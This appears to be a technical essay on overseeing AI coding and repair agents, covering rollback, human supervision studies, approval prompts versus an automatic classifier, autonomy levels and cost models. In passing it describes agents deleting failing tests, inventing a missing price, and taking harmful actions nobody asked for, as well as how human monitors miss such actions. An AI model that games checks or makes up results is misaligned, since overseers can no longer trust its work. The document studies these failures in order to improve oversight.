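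The 82 tasks probably overstate the benefit of rewinding, because many involve operations that are hard to reverse. The agent also learned after each submission which requirement it had failed, so it had good evidence that something was wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a more ordinary set of tasks, the agent succeeded 79% of the time when it pressed on, 71% when it started over with notes, and 83% when it rewound.

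### Isolation and rollback

Saved states work best when a run can't affect anything else. In the running example, each run can have its own copy of the repository, on a machine with no access to live systems. The harness copies back only the migrated file, and only after it passes the check. If the run fails, the harness deletes the copy, including any change to the shared setup file that could have broken the other 999 files.

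An agent that repairs a live computer system can't work this way, since its job is to change the system. It needs rollback, the ability to put the system back as it was. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repair faults in cloud services and can roll back their changes. Only one agent at a time may change anything. Before each repair, the software records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the software scores the severity of the system's problems based on alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them one by one, starting with the latest.

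STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that plants faults in simulated cloud services:

| | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 1 minute |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 20 minutes |
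| Retries with undo | 9 | 14 minutes |

The number of problems solved rose from three to nine out of thirteen, which is a big improvement, though the sample is small. The best competing agent solved six. Retries were nearly useless unless the system first cleaned up after the failed attempt.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), and the benchmark's own agent solved about 9%. The result is weaker than it looks because in eight of the problems, STRATUS relied on the planted fault vanishing when the failing component restarted. A real configuration error would still be there after a restart.

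The promise never to leave the system worse off also depends on how accurately the score measures harm. A repair that corrupted data without setting off an alert would count as an improvement. Undo doesn't protect customers during a repair, either. In one of the paper's examples, the severity score rises from 12 to 18 partway through a repair before falling to 9, and anyone using the service at the time would have noticed.

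Evidence from real operations is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists rollback among recommended practices for agents but found that the evidence for these practices came mainly from code repositories and test systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found that none of the 27 that dealt with rollback had measured recovery. The *AgentRewind* and *UndoBench* experiments have since begun to measure it, but only on test systems.

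### What can't be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to restore that state without anyone else's permission. And outsiders must not have seen the changed state or acted on it.

An email that has reached a customer fails the last condition, and so does a password posted in public, because deleting the message doesn't make people forget it. A company can refund a payment, but the customer may already have missed rent. Many ordinary engineering commands fail the first condition unless someone made a backup. Zhuang and colleagues mention dropping a column from a database, which discards its values, and rewriting a project's Git history, which can permanently remove old work.

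Restoring a file or an agent to an earlier state can cause new problems. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer add to it, and then restored the original, which erased the second writer's work. Merging the two sets of changes saved that work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to choose between overlapping changes. *Always-On Agents* describes restored agents that repeated an action they had already taken or regained a permission that should have expired.

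Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They put 333 in the class for tools that only read information. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes anything that sends information to outsiders. These labels are provisional. When one of them reviewed 150 tools with AI help, he rated 148, and only 75 of those ratings matched the original labels.

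A team can often keep irreversible steps out of an unattended run by splitting the task. For example, the agent can write an email without sending it, or prepare a database change and test it on a copy. In a test-file migration, the agent never needs to email anyone, access a live database or rewrite the project's history, so the simplest precaution is to withhold those permissions.

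## How well people supervise an agent while it works

Some mistakes can't be undone, and some failed runs would have succeeded if the agent had known one more fact. Both are reasons to keep a person involved during a run. "Supervision" can mean watching for errors, approving steps or answering the agent's questions, and how much it helps depends on which of these the person does.

If an agent deletes two failing tests during a migration, the engineer watching for errors has to notice that one step among dozens of sensible ones. Nothing marks the step as unusual, so the engineer needs steady attention and a good idea of what correct work looks like.

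In an approval system, the software stops before a risky command, such as one that deletes a folder, and waits for the engineer to answer yes or no. The engineer can do something else between requests, but has to judge each command, often without having followed the work that led to it.

Answering an agent's questions is the form of supervision that takes the least attention. An engineer can explain in one sentence whether "the same coverage" means the same number of tests or the same behaviour tested. But the agent has to detect that the instruction is unclear before it can ask.

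### Control rooms and cockpits

Factories and airlines had people supervise automatic systems long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation leaves operators with two tasks, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and tends to make both harder.

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour, so operators need an automatic alarm to detect rare faults. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check in real time that a computer is following its rules if it decides faster than they do and takes more into account. They can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

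Taking over from an automatic system is hard because skills fade without use and the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't get this time to prepare, and something has usually gone wrong already.

Bainbridge drew the half-hour limit on attention from other people's studies, and it sounds stricter than the original data. It goes back to experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began in the 1940s at the request of the Royal Air Force, in which people watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Their accuracy did decline, but only by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that.

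People supervise automation much worse when they have other work to do and the automation always behaves the same way. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. The software missed some of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to catch each of those.

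For one group, the software caught a constant share of faults, 88% for half the people and 56% for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels. After the fourth block, people with the changing software were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the constant software caught far fewer, whether theirs ran at 88% or 56%. They seem to have formed an early opinion of the software and stopped looking. When the researchers turned off the automatic correction for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught a smaller share of faults than the other group.

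By contrast, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the software was. An engineer who did nothing but watch one agent might therefore do fairly well, but would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Most of OpenAI's researchers have several running at once.

### Taking over from a machine

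A second experiment in the 1992 report was more encouraging about takeover. Participants handed one of three tasks to the software for ten minutes, then took it back and did it about as well as before. Ten minutes is probably too short for skills to fade, but people lose their grasp of the situation more quickly. When an expert system ran a navigation task and then failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control they had kept while the system was working made a large difference.

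Most measurements of people taking over from automation come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Average takeover times in this literature range from 0.87 seconds, when drivers had to brake for a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when they had a 60-second countdown. An earlier review of 25 studies found an average of about 3 seconds.

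Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the experiment, and when the warning was a sound or a vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing another visual task. But a faster takeover isn't necessarily better. One of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss found that drivers with more warning took over later and drove better afterwards.

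### What carries over to software

A driver has only seconds to take over because the car keeps moving, but an engineer can usually pause an agent's run with the files and log intact, and then read for an hour. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive, and a migration running on its own copy of a repository meets both conditions.

An engineer supervising an agent also has to build up a picture of what has happened. One who steps in at the agent's 60th command has to find out what the first 59 did. The engineer can pause the run to do this, but it still takes time.

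The decline in attention that Mackworth found matters only for long runs, and most stretches of agent work are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. Only about one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. These figures will soon be out of date, because people now give agents much longer jobs.

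Errors may be harder to spot in software than in a cockpit. Participants in the flight simulation knew that a fault would move a pointer away from the middle of its gauge. But a wrong line of code can look just like a right one, so even an alert person reading every line can miss it. The old studies of attention therefore probably understate how hard it is to spot an agent's errors.

### Watching agents for errors

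*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use software agents rarely monitored them in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. They mostly gave agents small, simple tasks and relied on reviewing the final output. This may be sensible for small tasks, but it leaves little data from ordinary use on how well real-time monitoring works.

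*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the visible checks fail. In the other two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect, such as an unhandled edge case. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit the result. The instructions told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

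They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Skill with Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The defects varied in difficulty, with 75% of participants fixing the easiest and 8% the hardest. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, presumably because they were reading and thinking, which a manager could mistake for idleness in an activity log.

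A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the drop fits the older finding that people relax once a machine seems to be working properly.

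The participants were mostly judging finished code, so the experiment doesn't show whether watching each step would have helped. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and a live view. They could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time.

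One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two people found out about this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to look at the right moment.

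The participants were running three tasks at once, which is realistic but makes errors easier to miss. In a follow-up study, people only had to judge completed runs, using summaries in three styles. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%. Each style was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable, so following the steps can make a supervisor more trusting even when the result is wrong.

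Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around requirements and assumptions and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

Experts can also use their knowledge of the field to check an agent's results. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of agents on three X-ray experiments. Errors that the person caught in someone else's work made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The lead agent's shares were slightly higher overall, at 18%, 25% and 22%. These percentages include only errors that somebody caught, not those that everyone missed. The person rarely fixed the errors but was useful for checking whether results made physical sense, while the agents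 mostly found problems by reading code and logs. A file migration needs less of that kind of judgment because a test suite can do much of the checking.

### Approving steps

Approval requests should get around the problem of attention, because the run stops until the person responds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of how well this works. The company hired 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (It never ran the command.)

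Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that screens each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers also stopped few commands that the classifier allowed. Of the 143 commands they stopped, the classifier also stopped 137. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

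The 13.6% rate is not a reliable estimate for a careful engineer, because the testers had no stake in the project, knew they were being evaluated, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. An engineer would surely look harder at a command aimed at the company's own database. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the comparison leaves out how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

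Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since that rate would be about right if 98% of the commands were safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan arrives once, describes the whole approach, and lets the user state a preference, whereas a user may see 40 permission requests in an afternoon. The high rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they are good at finding mistakes in them.

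Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A team that relies on approvals for safety would need to know how many of its engineers still see the requests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

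Even so, Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is consistent with its results if such requests are rare and go to someone who knows the system. A person who gets one request a week, about a database they maintain, is in a very different position from a tester on the 51st prompt. But no experiment here has tested reviewers in that position, so the advice rests more on common sense than on data.

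### Stepping in and answering questions

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to assess what an agent is doing while it works, because reviewing outputs misses errors and some actions are hard or impossible to reverse. It adds that testing beforehand can't cover everything, since a flexible agent may take steps that nobody listed in advance.

The premises are mostly right, but the conclusion also requires people to catch problems during a run that they would miss afterwards, and the experiments above give little reason to expect that. For irreversible actions, something has to intervene before the command runs, and in Anthropic's test a classifier did this far better than people. The argument is also weaker for closed workflows, where a team can list the permitted tools and withhold the dangerous ones.

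The better case for involving people during a run is that they know things the agent doesn't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of several systems, among them Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents did better with human involvement than alone. In another, Collaborative Gym, collaboration improved results with both real and simulated users, though communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users.

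Some kinds of involvement don't help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study in which letting users take part in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately. They cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Those experiments cover many kinds of AI and decisions, so they are only weak evidence about coding agents. A person who can't tell good work from bad may overrule a correct agent.

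Data from Claude Code suggest that people often help by supplying information. The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to provide missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These percentages are approximate because Claude classified the reasons.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but the rise may also be partly because users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. The data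 don't show whether the interruptions improved the work.

Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stops on its own, the most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stops to clarify a vague request (13%) or to get a missing password or other access (12%). Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

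The benefit of letting an agent ask questions depends heavily on whether it knows when to ask, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction in 30% of runs and otherwise always succeeds. A supervisor who catches 39% of the misreadings, the rate for silent defects in the Python experiment, would raise its success rate from 70% to about 82%. If the agent instead asked a question every time it was about to misread the instruction, and got a short answer, it would always succeed. If it asked only half of those times, it would succeed in 85% of runs, barely better than with the supervisor.

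People seem to welcome such questions. Half the participants in the first Magentic-UI study said they liked the agent's clarifying questions or wanted more of them, and two wanted them grouped into one interruption. But the agent can still fail after people tell it what they want. Both people who discovered the assumption about Washington residents asked for the resident price, and the agent failed to get it for either.

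In a closed workflow, a team can often answer an agent's questions before the run starts. If the first few migrated files show that the agent is unsure what "coverage" means, one sentence in the instructions can clarify the term for all 1,000 files, so nobody has to be available to explain it while the agent works. Instructions written in advance won't cover a question that arises only from what the agent finds in file 612. The agent can then stop work on that file, report that it is unfinished, and leave the question for an engineer while the other runs continue.

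### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can choose how much an agent does without involving its user, however capable the agent is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to act intentionally, including through tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many powerful tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

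The essay defines five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. The last column applies them to the migration example:

| Level and role | What the user does | In a test-file migration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | An engineer rewrites each file and asks for suggestions |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | An engineer takes the hard files and edits the agent's drafts of the others |
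| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts | The agent asks which of two testing styles to use |
| 4. Approver | Responds only to obstacles and consequential actions | The agent asks before it changes the shared setup file |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent works through every file alone |

The essay doesn't treat a higher level as better. It warns that approvers may lose interest and approve without thinking, and that small errors can build up when nobody intervenes. It suggests that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with two exceptions. One is work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. The other is a closed environment, such as an isolated test system, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. A migration on an isolated copy of a repository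 fits the second exception well.

The distinction between autonomy and capability accurately describes what a developer can build, but it is less helpful for deciding what to build, because the right level of autonomy still depends heavily on how often the agent fails and how serious the failures are. An agent's level in practice can also differ from the level it was designed for. An agent that requests approval for every command is designed for an approver, but if the user accepts everything without reading it, the requests only add delay and the agent is effectively running at level 5.

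A single level also doesn't describe a whole job well. In an unattended run with human fallback, an engineer may act as a consultant while writing the instructions, an observer during the run, and an operator after a failure. The evidence on supervision supports this division of work, because people seem to contribute more when they supply knowledge than when they watch for mistakes.

The essay proposes an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much user involvement an agent needs. A tester sets a target success rate and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who only gives approvals, then with one who also gives feedback, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The result depends partly on the user, since an expert's help is more useful than a beginner's. The method also assumes that help doesn't make the agent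 worse, though the essay notes that it can.

A team could adapt this to its own migration by comparing success rates and damage between files the agent migrated unattended and files where an engineer approved each command.

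## When human fallback costs less than supervision

Supervision takes a person's time on every run, while human fallback takes it only on runs that fail. Which costs less depends on how often the agent fails unsupervised, how many of those failures a supervisor would prevent, and how much damage undetected failures do.

### The comparison in minutes

Minutes of human work can serve as the unit for everything, including harm:

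- H is the time a person needs to do the task by hand.
- D is the extra time needed to take over a failed run, mostly spent finding out what the agent did.
- S is the time a person spends supervising a run.
- p and p′ are the chances that nobody has to take over, without and with supervision.
- q and q′ are the chances of a harmful failure that nobody detects, without and with supervision.
- L is the average cost of such a failure.

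The average human cost of a task is then:

- with fallback: (1 − p)(H + D) + qL
- with supervision: S + (1 − p′)(H + D) + q′L

Both arrangements also pay for the agent's computing and for any end review. If those costs are equal, they cancel, and fallback is cheaper when:

S > (p′ − p)(H + D) + (q − q′)L

Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to migrate a test file by hand, 10 more to take over a failed run, and 20 to supervise a run. The agent finishes 80% of files unattended and 95% with supervision. On average, fallback takes 0.20 × 70 = 14 minutes of the engineer's time per file, and supervision takes 20 + 0.05 × 70 = 23.5. Supervision adds 20 minutes and saves 10.5 minutes of takeover, so fallback takes 9.5 fewer minutes per file, not counting any harm the agent causes. For 1,000 files, the engineer would spend 233 hours with fallback, 392 with supervision, or 1,000 by hand.

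A better supervisor wouldn't change this result, because preventing every takeover would save only 14 minutes per file. Supervision can save more takeover time than it takes only if S is below (1 − p)(H + D), which a team can check before supervising any runs.

Supervision can become the better choice when undetected failures do enough harm. Let L be the loss from one such failure, measured in minutes. If supervision lowers the chance of an undetected harmful failure by one percentage point, it saves 0.01 × L per file, which exceeds 9.5 minutes once L is above 950 minutes, or about 16 hours. The loss from a bad test file is below that threshold if somebody later repairs it in an afternoon, but could be far above it if the file lets a billing error reach customers.

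### Trying real success rates

The 80% in the example is near the top of OpenAI's estimates for its own agents. This table uses the estimates reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) and assumes, as in the example, that taking over adds a sixth to the length of a task. The last two columns show the takeover time saved for each hour the task would take a person.

| Type of task | Success without help | Saved by perfect supervision | Saved if supervision prevents half of failures |
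|---|---|---|---|
| Checking on training runs | 79% | 15 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 38 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Inference code | 25% | 53 minutes | 26 minutes |

On a three-hour research task, a supervisor who prevented half of the failures could spend up to 57 minutes supervising and still break even. Supervision is much harder to justify when the agent's task is to watch a training run, because the supervisor could watch the run directly in the same time.

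Few studies report both p and p′ for the same work. *CAX-Agent* (2026) comes close for a closed technical workflow, writing scripts for engineering simulations. With its best recovery method, 84% of 150 runs needed no intervention and about 93% were completed. If every run without an intervention was completed, help raised the completion rate by about 9 points. In the migration example, that gain would save 6 minutes per file, so supervision would save time overall only if it took less than that.

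### OpenAI's try, review and redo calculation

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, made a similar calculation for office and professional work. They gave models 220 tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare the results, without labels, with work by human professionals. They then estimated how long a task would take if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the result, and did the task by hand if the result wasn't good enough:

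expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, experts took 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its work on 39% of tasks. If an expert reviews every result and redoes the other 61% of tasks by hand, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes. That makes GPT-5 1.12 times as fast as an expert, compared with 90 times as fast if review and redoing are left out.

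| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A model saves time here only if w is above roughly (M + R)/H, or about 28%. GPT-4o was well below that, so using it would have slowed the experts down. All four models are more than a year old, so the formula is now more useful than the results.

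The last column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it is too optimistic if a model keeps failing the same tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it could also be too pessimistic, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and later attempts should then do better.

Redoing all work that didn't beat an expert's is also a very strict policy. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. A team that accepted the rest would redo at most 18% of tasks and work about 2.2 times as fast as an unaided expert.

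The calculation compares using a model plus human fallback with using no model, so it doesn't include supervision. It does include the time a person spends reviewing every result, which is large but cancels in the inequality. If an automatic check that took no time could replace that review, one try with GPT-5 would be 1.6 times as fast as an expert, and even GPT-4o would save a little time. This is why fallback suits closed workflows so well.

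Patwardhan and colleagues left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which occurred in about 3% of GPT-5's losing work, or at most 2% of all its work. If reviewers missed half of those mistakes, an average loss of about 80 hours per missed mistake would cancel the 44 minutes GPT-5 saves per task.

### Sending hard cases to a person first

With human fallback, the agent gets every task first. A team can also send some tasks straight to a person, and a branch of machine learning called learning to defer studies which ones to send. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. This rule is better than deferring whenever the model is very uncertain, because the task may be just as hard for the person, in which case handing it over gains nothing.

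In the migration example, sending a file straight to an engineer takes H = 60 minutes, and a failed agent attempt adds D = 10 minutes to that. If the agent succeeds with probability p, trying it first takes (1 − p) × 70 minutes on average, which is less than 60 whenever p is above D/(H + D), or 14%. So the agent should attempt even files that it will probably fail, as long as failures are harmless and a check catches them. With a 2% chance of an undetected failure that adds 950 minutes, the threshold rises to 41%.

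Whether to ask a person also depends on how busy that person is. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models experts with a queue. Its best policy defers a question to an expert when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the loss from a review, including the delay to later questions. If a wrong answer loses 100 minutes and a review loses 10, the system should defer whenever the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If a long queue raises the loss from a review to 30 minutes, the threshold falls to 70%.

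Only expert review shows whether an answer was right, so a system gets no feedback on the answers it accepts without review. A lucky early run can therefore make it overestimate the model's accuracy and stop requesting the reviews that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, not on agents, but a team that relies on fallback has the same problem, because it finds out about the runs that fail the check but learns nothing about q from those that pass unless someone inspects a sample of them.

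The alternative to the agent can be another model instead of a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) studies how to choose among experts that differ in accuracy and cost. A team could use the same approach to send a failed file to a stronger model before sending it to an engineer.

### What the inequality leaves out

If the agent works through 1,000 files overnight and fails on 200, one engineer would need about 29 working days to take over all of them, so the last file would wait almost six weeks. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, total waiting grows roughly with the square of the backlog, so 200 failed files cause about 16 times as much waiting as 50. But supervising all 1,000 runs would take the same engineer 49 days, so delay favours supervision mainly when somebody needs a particular result soon, such as a fix for a broken build that stops ten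 people from working.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If each half-hour run needed 20 minutes of human attention, every researcher would need about two full-time supervisors. People can watch several runs at once, but they then catch fewer mistakes, so S and p′ both fall. Twenty one-minute interruptions are also worse than one 20-minute block, because the engineer has to remember each time what the run was about.

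A failed run can leave a draft that looks better than it is. *SWE-Residual* (2026) had agents continue the flawed work of other agents. They could have started over, but none did. In the continuations that failed, they got only 10% to 20% of the failing tests to pass and usually didn't address what the earlier agent had missed. Engineers may do better, but the study didn't test them.

In the example, takeover time would favor supervision only if D rose from 10 minutes to 73. That is longer than the whole task takes by hand, and an engineer can avoid most of it by deleting the draft after a few minutes. The notes may still be worth keeping. In *PAUSE* (2026), agents resumed 223 failed runs from just before the first code edit, and only 9 (4%) succeeded with no further help. The success rate was higher with a new repair plan from outside, so some of the failed runs had evidently investigated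 the problem well enough.

An engineer who has followed a run may need less time to review the result. In the example, supervision would take half a minute less than fallback if it shortened the review of a file by 10 minutes. However, people who follow an agent's steps can become too trusting, as the studies of Magentic-UI suggested. The inequality also assumes that a person who takes over always gets the task right. In the example, people take over four times as often with fallback, so they have more chances to make errors.

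Engineers who only see the files an agent couldn't handle get no practice on easy ones, so they may lose skill, and H and D may rise over time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends closer involvement when people are still learning a skill, even if the agent could do the work. A team could have new engineers migrate a few files by hand, which would probably teach them more than watching an agent do it.

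### When supervision wins

Supervision is easiest to justify when an agent can do something irreversible. If a failure takes four engineers a week to repair, or 9,600 working minutes, lowering its chance by one percentage point saves an average of 96 minutes per run. But supervisors may lower it by less. Suppose 1% of runs include a disastrous command, and supervisors stop 13.6% of those commands, the rate among the paid testers in Anthropic's permission experiment. Supervision then saves time overall only if the repair takes more than about 7,000 minutes. If the agent can do its job without permission to run such commands, withholding that permission takes less time than either supervision or human fallback.

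Weak checks are harder to notice because they make fallback look quick. Suppose an agent gets 75 files in 100 right. A good check accepts those 75 and 5 of the wrong ones, so p is 0.80 and q is 0.05 if every accepted error does harm. A poor check accepts the same 75 and 20 of the wrong ones, so p rises to 0.95 and q to 0.20. The engineers' takeover work falls from 14 minutes per file to 3.5, but the poor check takes more time overall if each undetected failure loses the team more than 70 minutes.

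A supervisor who caught 39% of the undetected failures, the rate for silent defects in the Python experiment, would lower q from 0.20 to about 0.12. Twenty minutes of supervision would then save time overall if each undetected failure wasted more than about 256 minutes. Improving the check would often be a better use of time, since the team does that work once, while supervision takes the same time on every file.

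The assumption that the agent costs the same with or without supervision doesn't hold when runs are expensive. If a failed run wastes $500 of computing and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, each failure wastes the equivalent of 300 minutes of the engineer's time. Preventing 15 more failures per 100 runs then saves an average of 45 minutes per run, plus the 10.5 minutes of takeover, which is well over the 20 minutes spent on supervision. Stopping a failing run early would also save some of the money, even if the task still failed.

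Ambiguous instructions are another reason to involve a person, because a short answer can raise p a great deal. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they cut its prompts to 42% of their original length, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A person can supply that context without watching the run.

### Mixed designs

A team can buy most of the benefit of supervision for a few minutes if it asks for attention only at the points where attention helps. Questions before the run are the cheapest version. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much the timing of an answer matters. They removed one piece of information from a task's instructions and supplied it after the agent had used a set share of its expected steps. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

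| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | In the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Code repair, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In code repair, even very late answers helped, although Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. Early answers were clearly the most valuable, but the small differences mean little because each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model.

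These percentages are values of p if a team allows three attempts and has a check that detects success. Supplying a missing goal early in a code repair raises p by 40 points, which would save 28 minutes of takeover in the migration example. If answering a question about the goal took 2 minutes and only one file in ten was missing its goal, asking about every file would still save slightly more time than it took. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) defines the value of a clarification as the expected loss without it minus the cost of asking. This overstates the value because an agent can still fail after it gets the answer.

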